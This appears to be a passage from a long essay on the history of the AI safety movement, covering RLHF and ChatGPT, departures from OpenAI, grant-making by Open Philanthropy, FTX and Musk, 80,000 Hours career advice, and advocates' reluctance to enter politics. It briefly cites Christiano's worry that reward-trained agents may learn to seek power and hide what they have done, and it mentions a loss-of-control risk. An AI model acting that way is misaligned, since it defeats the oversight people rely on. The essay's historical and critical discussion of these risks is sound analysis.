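He also objects to how "harmless" came to be understood. The examples in Anthropic's second paper were largely about gender bias, insulting language and contested political opinions, and he calls the result ideological control under the name of alignment. Even people who reject that description can accept his narrower point that much of this work protects a company's reputation. A reader suggested, more favourably, that teaching a model to refuse requests for pornography may be practice for teaching it to refuse requests for instructions to make a biological weapon. Most alignment staff at OpenAI similarly saw their company's filters as a step towards guarding against catastrophe.

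So by the end of 2022 people who called themselves alignment researchers had helped to build conversational assistants at all three companies.

### How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT's success?

ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI development. If RLHF made that investment possible, Christiano and his colleagues greatly accelerated the technology they feared. In a later essay defending his work, Christiano argued that the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to imitate examples of good conversations, a method called supervised learning that needs no reward model.

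Ngo finds this suspect and credits Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, with explaining why. Ngo's own main evidence is the InstructGPT result. But the headline comparison was with the original GPT-3, which had not learned from example answers, so beating it does not show that RLHF is better than imitation. Ngo replies that a graph in the paper makes the relevant comparison, and it does compare every model with a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had learned from examples.

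Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of its particular raters. OpenAI had tested this with raters who supplied none of the training data. Their preferences were similar to those of the original raters, but they were doing similar ratings under similar instructions. Ngo at first thought Barnes's point changed little, but later conceded that it could greatly shrink the hundredfold advantage.

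Ngo's other example is the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which sometimes called itself Sydney. It gave what he calls "fairly unhinged" answers, and he says it had not been through RLHF. But Bing's chatbot differed from ChatGPT in other ways too, so the contrast proves little by itself. Hassabis's remark is better evidence, because he ran a rival company and had doubted the method.

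RLHF almost certainly made chatbots better. It is much less certain that the boom would have come later without it, since a somewhat worse ChatGPT might also have amazed people who had never talked to a language model. Ngo does not claim to know whether RLHF sped up the boom. He objects that Christiano published a striking result about RLHF but left it out when he assessed RLHF's effects, and that the first version of the assessment did not mention ChatGPT.

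Christiano's other defence was the overhang argument, that avoiding RLHF would only have made later progress more sudden. One reader of Ngo's history defended a careful version, in which the important thing is how long people have to work with AI that is almost dangerous. If such AI arrives early, the world has fewer chips to speed through that stage, so the stage lasts longer. Another reader replied that the timing had been close to the worst possible, because AI may begin to improve itself just as spending on chips is rising fastest.

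### Was it safety work?

Ngo concludes that the term "alignment research" no longer refers to anything reliably good for the world. Some quantitative evidence supports the claim that it has merged with capabilities research. *Safetywashing*, a study of the tests that safety researchers use, found that about half of those it examined correlated highly with general capability, including tests of whether a model satisfies human preferences. A company can therefore improve its score on such a test just by training a more capable model. The finding doesn't show that raising the score makes a model more capable, and it doesn't account for the other half of the tests.

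Marks accepts much of the history. He read about Christiano's decisions and thought he would have made the same ones, so he agreed that if they had made things worse, he should reconsider his own career. But he does not think Ngo has shown that they did. He considers language models a safer basis for AI than the likely alternatives, and he thinks a researcher who avoids every question that bears on capabilities will do bad science.

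Ngo agrees about the science. He wants people to look for explanations instead of asking only whether a method works, though he does not want a stricter rule about which questions they may ask. He praises Olah's early research on the inner workings of neural networks as a search for explanations. Marks answers that practical use is a good way to find out which insights are real, and that many people in Olah's field think the field is full of illusory progress.

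Christiano's old standard of differential progress cannot settle the argument, because nobody can measure progress in safety and progress in capabilities on the same scale. One commenter suggested that a project producing a unit of safety for each unit of capability would still improve on the present balance, and another asked what a unit was. A company might add one researcher to its safety team and one to its capabilities team, but equal hiring doesn't show whether the safety researcher will solve the important problems before the capabilities researcher makes them urgent.

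### Why people left and why they stayed

| Researcher | Moves up to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI (2017); Alignment Research Center (2021); US government (2024) |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI; DeepMind (2019); UK AI Safety Institute (2024) |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind; OpenAI (2021); Anthropic (2024) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI (2015); Anthropic (2024) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI (2022); independent forecasting and advocacy (2024) |
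| Richard Ngo | DeepMind (2018); Cambridge (2020); OpenAI (2021); independent research (2024) |

Christiano was running OpenAI's language model alignment team when he left in January 2021. He said he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and he founded a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, to do it. Hilton later joined him there. A reader cited these moves as evidence against Ngo's view that prestige explains a great deal, since both men had left famous employers for an obscure one. Ngo replied that the benefits of a prestigious job diminish after a few years, so people who leave one may still have joined for the prestige.

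Leike resigned from OpenAI in public protest in May 2024. He and Sutskever had led its "superalignment" team, and the company had promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured when it made the promise. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to new products. He objected to how OpenAI treated safety research but still believed in doing such research at a frontier company, and he joined Anthropic the same month.

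Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left the same year because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Astral Codex Ten recounts that he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit that warns about AI. One commenter on Ngo's history noted that Kokotajlo's reputation for integrity is deserved, but that people listen to him partly because he once worked at OpenAI, and someone with the foresight never to join would have had trouble getting noticed.

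Irving gave a milder reason when he went to work for the British government. He still thought that safety work at companies was often worth doing even though it sped up AI, but he found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day".

The few people who made these public statements are unrepresentative, partly because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that discouraged criticism. Christiano signed the standard agreement and did not discuss it publicly until someone asked him in 2026. He disputes one published account of how far it restricted him, but a former employee's silence is still poor evidence of satisfaction. Ngo wrote in August 2026 that nobody had publicly resigned from Anthropic over its decision to push the frontier of AI, and Jacob Coxon left with a public warning a few weeks later.

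Marks's reasons for staying at Anthropic are narrower than the founders' reasons for starting it. He says his main purpose is not to help Anthropic win, and he would like companies to be required to spend substantial computing power on safety research that they publish. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work reveals how Anthropic trains its models and some would help competitors. He also doubts that safety-minded staff should stay in order to have influence inside the company, because he expects employees to lose their bargaining power as AI does more of the research.

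Although he works in the industry himself, he tells newcomers that he thinks speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He recommends independent research groups and government institutes as well as the companies' safety teams, and he warns that people who work for AI companies may exaggerate the good a recruit could do there.

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. One of his reasons was that companies now train agents to maximise reward, which may teach them to seek power and hide what they have done.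 He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to make the risk acceptable, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

A former OpenAI safety researcher replied that association with the company had led people like Christiano, and the researcher too, to behave with less integrity. The researcher also resigned from an online forum where Christiano's views were influential. Others thought that some careful people should give up part of their freedom to speak publicly to gain influence inside powerful institutions. A commenter quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the committee require safety measures and halt a model's release. The committee therefore has more formal power than Christiano had as an employee. But neither the power to halt releases nor the rule Altman proposed in 2015 would have prevented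 the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

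## How grants and career advice steered newcomers

For most of the 2000s, hardly any employer would pay someone to work on AI extinction risk. A few donors funded a handful of people to do so full time, and career advisers later encouraged many more to apply for such work. If those donors and advisers favoured technical work, that may be why the field produced so many researchers and so few campaigners. But they may simply have supported what believers already wanted to do.

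### The first donors

In early 2011 the Singularity Institute told GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and between a third and a half of that, $250,000, came from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. A good programmer in Silicon Valley could earn far more elsewhere, so money is unlikely to have drawn people to the institute, but the lack of it limited how many could stay.

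Small donors continued to support the institute after it became MIRI and narrowed its work to mathematics. Its director, Soares (2015), reported that the summer 2015 fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400 each. It was MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then, and it came before professional grant-makers took an interest in theory or any large foundation had given MIRI a grant for general support.

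### Musk's $10 million

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 was several times what MIRI spent in a year. The Cambridge risk centre, which Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, but it gave no exact shares (CSER, 2015). So the organisers had chosen a mainly technical programme before anyone applied.

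Nearly 300 applicants competed for grants, and 37 teams won about $7 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Christiano won a grant to study AI that does what a human overseer would have wanted if involved, an early form of his later work on supervision. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won one to build simplified models of alignment problems. But the programme also paid Peter Asaro to study who is legally liable when an autonomous machine causes harm, and Heather Roff to study human control of weapons. The largest grant listed, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the total, went to Bostrom for a strategy and policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

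A modest grant could create a job at a small project. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that $49,310 from the programme, with a little from Bostrom's institute, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Another $69,000 went to a project on AI and the future of work, which included a summit in Washington for policymakers and the heads of funding agencies. This was policy work, but far from a campaign against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* records that the project's organisers wanted a calmer discussion than the "alarmist" one they saw in the press.

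Open Philanthropy, which gives away mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had made AI risk a priority in March 2015. One of its officers read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei and concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In explaining the grant, it listed the risk that more attention to AI safety would lead to "counterproductive regulation", though it expected the grant to reduce that risk on balance.

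The programme's organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, later became the field's leading approach.

### Open Philanthropy, MIRI and OpenAI

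Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main grant-maker, and by 2023 it had given $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff. These are some of its best-known grants:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | More projects in Musk's programme |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support, with a board seat |
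| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | General support |
| 2018 | MIRI | $150,000 | Stipends for people changing careers |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years | A new policy institute in Washington |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years | General support |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 over two years | General support |

Before its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy examined the institute's research unusually closely. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed five recent papers and results in agent foundations that MIRI had chosen, and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Overall, the advisers' discussion suggested that the five together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years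 without a supervisor. They also agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had more time to discuss the work with its researchers. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions the longest, was the most favourable. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly because its own judgement might be wrong and partly to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, so its doubts reduced the number of jobs in alignment theory, at least for a while.

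The next year a highly regarded machine-learning researcher praised MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) that its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but that it now saw a better case that the research might be extremely valuable. It raised its support to about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI announced that the share was roughly 60 per cent by 2020. MIRI could still pursue ideas that its largest donor doubted, which counts against the view that Open Philanthropy funded only its own preferred approach.

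#### Why it paid OpenAI

OpenAI received $10 million a year, eight times what MIRI received annually under the grant made later in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger partnership. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence than an organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also wanted safety research to gain legitimacy and offer leading researchers better careers.

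Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. As a director he received information and could vote, but he could not veto what OpenAI built.

The published explanation also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers by then, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could take these ties into account, but the advice was still not independent. The year before, Amodei and Christiano had also helped assess MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy.

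It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, includes a warning that one director's influence on a board is difficult to establish. One participant recalled that Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation and could have got the money without it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the same year. She was one of the four directors, a majority of the board, who voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

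Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute over whether the grant did harm. Critics think it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, and that the grant gave its funder a say over safety. The $30 million was probably more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI received as a non-profit, a substantial sum in 2017, though Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. The defenders may be right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but if OpenAI could have replaced the money that easily, it is less clear why the grant should have bought much influence.

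### The FTX money

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion, with AI among its main interests. Its head was Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI in 2016. The fund also gave many people outside its staff budgets to distribute, so a newcomer could get a grant from somebody they had met at a conference. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views about AI.

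By that summer the fund had committed about $130 million across all its causes. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned on 10 November 2022, and the FTX exchange filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people never received grants they had been promised, and others worried that the bankrupt company's lawyers would demand money back. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. The field lost its most free-spending donor just as the public became interested in its subject, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two events on people's careers. The fund lasted only nine months, and it cannot explain choices that early advocates had made years before.

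Bankman-Fried had become a donor partly because of career advice. When he was a student, he met William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who later advised the Future Fund. MacAskill suggested that Bankman-Fried might do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away.

### How 80,000 Hours ranked careers

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd had founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. The charity, named after the number of hours in a typical career, advises people on how to do the most good with theirs. It judges a problem by three factors:

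- **Scale** is how much good would result from solving the problem.
- **Tractability**, which it also calls solvability, is how much of the problem extra effort would solve.
- **Neglectedness** is how few people already work on it, and so how much one more person adds.

In the mathematical version, tractability is the percentage of a problem that a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person increases those resources. Multiplying these by the scale gives the benefit of an average recruit. A particular recruit then adjusts this for personal fit, meaning how well they are likely to do in that job compared with other people in it.

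Suppose a mathematics graduate is choosing between technical research and policy. All the figures here are invented:

| Step | Technical research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk if people solved the whole problem | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| People already working on it | 100 | 25 |
| Increase from one more person | 1% | 4% |
| Share solved for each 1% increase | 0.02% | 0.01% |
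| Benefit of an average recruit | 0.001 points | 0.002 points |
| This graduate compared with an average recruit | 5 times as good | Equally good |
| Benefit of this graduate | 0.005 points | 0.002 points |

Suppose an average recruit would do twice as much good in policy as in research, because so few people work on policy. A graduate with a strong talent for research should still choose research, while a lawyer with the opposite strengths should choose policy. If most people who read the advice are mathematicians and programmers, weighing talent as well as neglect in this way will send most of them into technical work, even when policy is the more neglected field.

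The answer also depends heavily on tractability, the figure people find hardest to estimate. If a 1 per cent increase in policy staff solved 0.03 per cent of the problem instead of 0.01 per cent, even the mathematician should choose policy. Someone who thought in 2015 that governments would never listen could put tractability near zero and rule out policy for almost everyone.

### From doctorates to companies and government

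80,000 Hours was still best known around 2014 for promoting earning to give, the advice that Bankman-Fried had followed. In 2015 MacAskill wrote that only a small proportion of its readers should earn to give in the long term, and the charity put more emphasis on working directly on important problems. It came to routinely recommend a doctorate in machine learning to readers who worried about AI and had the right skills. The degree could lead to academic research, a job at OpenAI or DeepMind, or AI policy work that drew on technical expertise.

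But a doctorate takes about five years, and the companies were already hiring. In 2018 the charity's podcast released an episode called "PhD or programming?" with Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, and Daniel Ziegler, who had left a doctorate at Stanford for OpenAI. They explained how a good software engineer could move into AI safety without a doctorate. This opened the career to more people and made the frontier companies a more obvious place to work, since they employed many engineers.

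The charity also offered detailed advice about policy well before ChatGPT. In 2017 it published a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy by Miles Brundage, then at Bostrom's institute, and in 2019 Niel Bowerman wrote a long case for building expertise in American AI policy. The advice pointed readers towards research institutes, congressional offices and federal agencies much more than towards public campaigning.

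80,000 Hours later became more cautious in its advice about working at AI companies. In a 2023 review, Benjamin Hilton wrote that a job at a leading AI company could be very valuable but could also be harmful, depending on the role. In 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, Raymond Arnold of LessWrong urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. The charity kept listing OpenAI jobs that it considered focused on safety or security. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the world prepare for AGI, and it still recommends both research and policy work.

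Some people think this advice mainly benefits the companies. A critic on the EA Forum complained that effective altruism's work on AI safety had become a source of talent for Anthropic. A reader replied that, in their experience, effective altruists made up under a quarter of the companies' trust and safety teams but over 80 per cent of the staff on the least glamorous independent projects. These figures are one person's impression, and trust and safety teams deal largely with product misuse, so the figures do not show where most people who took the advice ended up.

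### A recommendation withdrawn

A post on the EA Forum, apparently from 2022, urged more people at the start of their careers to try technical safety research. Its author estimated that only 100 to 200 people did this research full time, even though 80,000 Hours had strongly recommended it for years. He thought capable people ruled themselves out too early because they compared themselves with the few researchers they knew and decided that their own strengths must lie elsewhere. He wanted them to start with the career that would do the most good if they excelled at it, test it for a few months, and move to the next option only with good evidence that the first did not suit them.

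A commenter with policy experience objected that policy research was also badly neglected, and that someone heading for government might do better to spend those months learning about it. The author accepted this and softened several passages. In May 2023 he withdrew the conclusion, writing that most effective altruists early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance through research, policy work or advocacy, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment or were especially well suited to something else. The main reason he gave was that governance now seemed more tractable than he had thought, and alignment research less so.

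He still endorsed much of the original reasoning. His method was close to that of 80,000 Hours, and both based their recommendations on guesses about tractability. He revised his guess roughly six months after ChatGPT came out, when politicians had begun to pay attention. His original complaint is also evidence against giving career advisers too much credit or blame. If years of prominent advice had produced no more than 200 full-time researchers, most readers were not simply following it.

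### How many people took these jobs

Hilton estimated for 80,000 Hours in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research. Stephen McAleese counted staff at individual organisations that year and reached similar figures, with about 300 people in technical work and 100 in other work. In 2025 he updated his estimate to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff.

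Technical staff roughly doubled in three years, while non-technical staff grew fivefold. The estimates depend on who is included, particularly at AI companies, where the same engineer may work on safety and on the product. They also combine policy researchers with advocates, so they don't show how many people became campaigners. But McAleese's counting method alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

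### Did the grants create the preference for technical work?

The order of events suggests that large funders didn't create the split between alignment theorists and company founders, because the people doing the work had chosen their direction before they got the money. MIRI planned to solve alignment through theory long before Open Philanthropy existed, and it carried on when Open Philanthropy refused it a larger grant in 2016. OpenAI was already running when it approached Open Philanthropy. Musk funded a research programme after leading AI researchers had signed a letter asking for research.

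Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund policy work when it found a team it trusted. Almost four years before ChatGPT, it granted $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology under Jason Matheny, nearly twice what it gave OpenAI. Technical researchers still outnumbered everyone else by about three to one in 2022, but a single institute could employ only so many people, and this one studied technology and national security broadly.

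Grants clearly affected how many people could act on their preferences. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a $150,000 grant to MIRI for the 2018 stipends, which were for programmers who wanted to leave their jobs and work on safety full time. Someone who accepted a stipend was already interested in AI safety, but might otherwise have stayed in an ordinary software job. There was no comparable route for someone who wanted to spend six months learning to organise a protest. Later, the Future of Life Institute supported the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy.

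Funders also relied on a small group of advisers. Amodei helped to judge the applications to Musk's programme in 2015 and MIRI's papers in 2016, and was at OpenAI when it received its grant. Open Philanthropy said that its preference for safety research close to the most capable AI came partly from him and its other technical advisers. Some researchers therefore helped to form the funders' views, and the grants then made those views more influential among newcomers who had never met those researchers.

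Richer sponsors have since funded technical research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project, with £27 million in total support and backers that include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million during that fundraiser. MIRI had already turned from mathematics to persuading the public and governments, so the gift followed the change of direction, much as in the earlier cases.

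The best evidence would be the applications that funders turned down. Funders would bear much of the responsibility for the split if they had refused many requests for money to lobby or campaign before 2023. If hardly anyone had asked, the explanation would have to be the believers themselves. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 that it could not share the rejected proposals from Musk's programme, and the successful ones cannot show what else people would have done with the money.

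## Why few chose politics or public campaigning before 2023

Early advocates considered politics from the beginning, and several wrote down why they stayed out of it. They expected governments to ignore them or pass useless rules. They feared that publicity would start an arms race or a partisan dispute, and that a law would slow only the most careful developers. They also worried that the public would take them for cranks and that AI companies would stop listening to them. Most of these fears were reasonable when people first voiced them, but those from 2003 could be outdated by 2018.

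### Would governments listen?

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky considered regulation harmful, along with "relinquishment", or giving up the technology, and favoured selective support for projects. He expected that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, the final rules would be "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make an AI Friendly.

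Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who also expected superintelligence, disagreed. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. Later that month Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Yudkowsky said that no supporter of regulation had yet managed this. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, not on confidence in regulation itself. That was a good reason to look for a workable rule, but it did not show that one existed.

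Yudkowsky's challenge to Hibbard to name a specific rule was fair in 2003. For all anyone knew, a few programmers might build an AGI on ordinary computers, and no inspector could have told their program from any other. Twenty years later the most capable models needed thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so regulators could measure the computing power used in training. European Union law now presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Yudkowsky himself proposed such a rule in 2023, when he asked governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI.

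In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued more generally that a plan requiring everyone's cooperation was hopeless. A plan that needs a majority, such as a new law, could work, but its supporters would need luck and decades to build a movement. He warned that the vast majority of movements come to nothing and are mostly left out of history books. He preferred plans that need only enough talent and money in one place, because raising $100 million is much easier than changing world politics.

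Fourteen years passed between that chapter and ChatGPT, about as long as some successful movements have needed. Yudkowsky could not have known he had that long. He also expected a sudden takeoff, which would give a movement few accidents to point to before it happened.

For some time, events supported the pessimists about politics. In October 2016 the White House concluded in a report on the future of AI that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened human civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong, but no such regulation followed. Altman had called for regulation in 2015 but doubted that it was possible. Governments did give roles to people with other expertise. Jason Matheny, formerly of Bostrom's institute, co-chaired the task force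 that wrote the American government's strategic plan for AI research in 2016. A believer who wanted to influence policy quietly could therefore have found a government job, though public warnings about extinction would probably not have persuaded ministers to act.

### Arms races and careless rivals

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that merely talking about a race could be dangerous. If officials come to believe that AI will give one country a decisive advantage, they may start a race. Warning officials that superintelligence could destroy the world also means telling them that it would be very powerful.

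The fear was partly right, since Transformer credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with helping to motivate OpenAI's founding, and Musk and Altman both responded to the danger by starting a laboratory. But they learned of it from books and people they knew, without any mass campaign. Avoiding the general public did not keep the idea from the people most able to act on it, and it meant that few others were asking those people to hold back.

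Governments had other reasons to race. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee described the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as China's "Sputnik moment". If he was right, DeepMind, a safety-minded company, did more to start the international race by demonstrating AlphaGo than any warning about extinction did.

The related worry that restraint would hold back the wrong people goes back at least to a 2001 mailing-list exchange. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed that humanity give up its most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky told someone who sympathised with Joy that slowing down increased the risk, and mentioned rogue factions working in secret. He accused Joy of treating a 60 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk as the same total disaster. If, to use his numbers, a careful project carried a 20 per cent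 chance of extinction and a secret one carried 60 per cent, a ban that only the careful project obeyed would triple the risk.

This objection is sound against a rule that people can easily evade, but much weaker against a national rule that binds every company able to train a frontier model. Voluntary restraint burdens careful companies most, which is partly why Amodei wanted a law in 2026. The objection still has force across borders.

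### Party politics and respectability

Rationalists had a more general distaste for politics. In *Politics Is the Mind-Killer* (2007), one of the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that people in political debates treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument on their own side and attacking every one on the other. He advised writers to avoid examples from current politics when they could. The essay was about clear thinking rather than AI policy, but many readers concluded from it that politics makes people stupid.

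In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that large companies might spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done about the link between smoking and cancer. He thought most existing scepticism was honest. The possibility gave advocates a reason for caution, since a campaign could provoke an opposing one, but also a reason to start early, before the companies had so much money at stake.

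The fear of looking foolish affected what advocates asked for. When Huw Price announced the Cambridge risk centre in November 2012, he told reporters that people tended to see the danger as a "flakey concern", and that he and his colleagues wanted to bring it into "the respectable scientific community". In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, mocked the concern by comparing worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. An American think tank gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, among whom it counted Musk and Hawking.

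Winning over scientists first worked fairly well. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who had won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a public warning about extinction. Few people could have made the warning more credible. The risk of ridicule also remained. In September 2026 a senior House Democrat told Axios that people who brought in "extreme predictions" usually undermined their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

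But when researchers keep quiet to protect their reputations, they can make others more reluctant to speak. If a hundred researchers are privately worried and ninety keep quiet so as not to look odd, each sees only ten people who agree. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety described something like this in 2023, when he said people wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". In the LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), the organiser of a volunteer education project recalled that the community's thinkers had little faith in the wider media and sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach.

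### The people who criticised OpenAI

Scott Alexander's December 2015 essay was the best-known early criticism of OpenAI. Sutskever accepted much of it in a private email, so it had some effect on how the founders planned to build AGI. It did not make them reconsider building it. OpenAI released the email eight years later, during its dispute with Musk.

Ben Hoffman, a writer in the rationalist community, went further in *OpenAI Makes Humanity Less Safe* (2017), published soon after Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI. He wrote that some people had warned that safety research needed to come before more powerful AI, and that donors had believed them and given money, which then went into making the problem worse. Open Philanthropy itself made the main opposing argument, that a seat on OpenAI's board was worth paying for.

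In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites the comments under Hoffman's post, and under a later one by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, as evidence that the community deeply resisted challenging powerful institutions. When he reread Shimi's post in 2026, Ngo found that he had once given it a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary vote on LessWrong. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been. He knows of very few other public discussions of the subject from before ChatGPT. One is a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who had worked there.

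Ngo's later regret may color how he judges his younger self, but the vote was recorded at the time. It also shows, on a small scale, how a community can discourage criticism without forbidding it. Shimi could still publish, but each downvote made the post less prominent and showed other critics how readers might receive them.

People who valued access to OpenAI had reason to fear alienating it. In the autumn of 2023, according to several news reports, Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. But access is useful only if people can eventually use it to change something, and advocates who never criticised the company in public gave its leaders little reason to fear losing their support.

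### Researchers and organisers who did take up politics

Governance research at Oxford and Cambridge was the main exception to the community's avoidance of politics. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what is politically distinctive about superintelligence. Because people with different values would want different ideal policies, they looked for changes of direction that people with many different starting points should all favour, which they compared to the arrows of a vector field. For example, if AI could make the world enormously richer, a policy that gives everyone at least a small share becomes cheaper to adopt and more attractive to nearly everybody.

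At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, Allan Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", meaning how countries might handle the transition to advanced AI and what global policy could achieve. He thought much more work was needed before anyone could design such a policy. The next year, researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. These researchers wrote for officials and experts and trained people who later advised governments, but they did not try to build public support.

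The Future of Life Institute campaigned most publicly. In July 2015 it published an open letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Two years later it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, and millions of people watched it. The institute was willing to campaign for a ban on one kind of AI. But the signers of the weapons letter also worried about "creating a major public backlash against AI" that would deprive society of its benefits.

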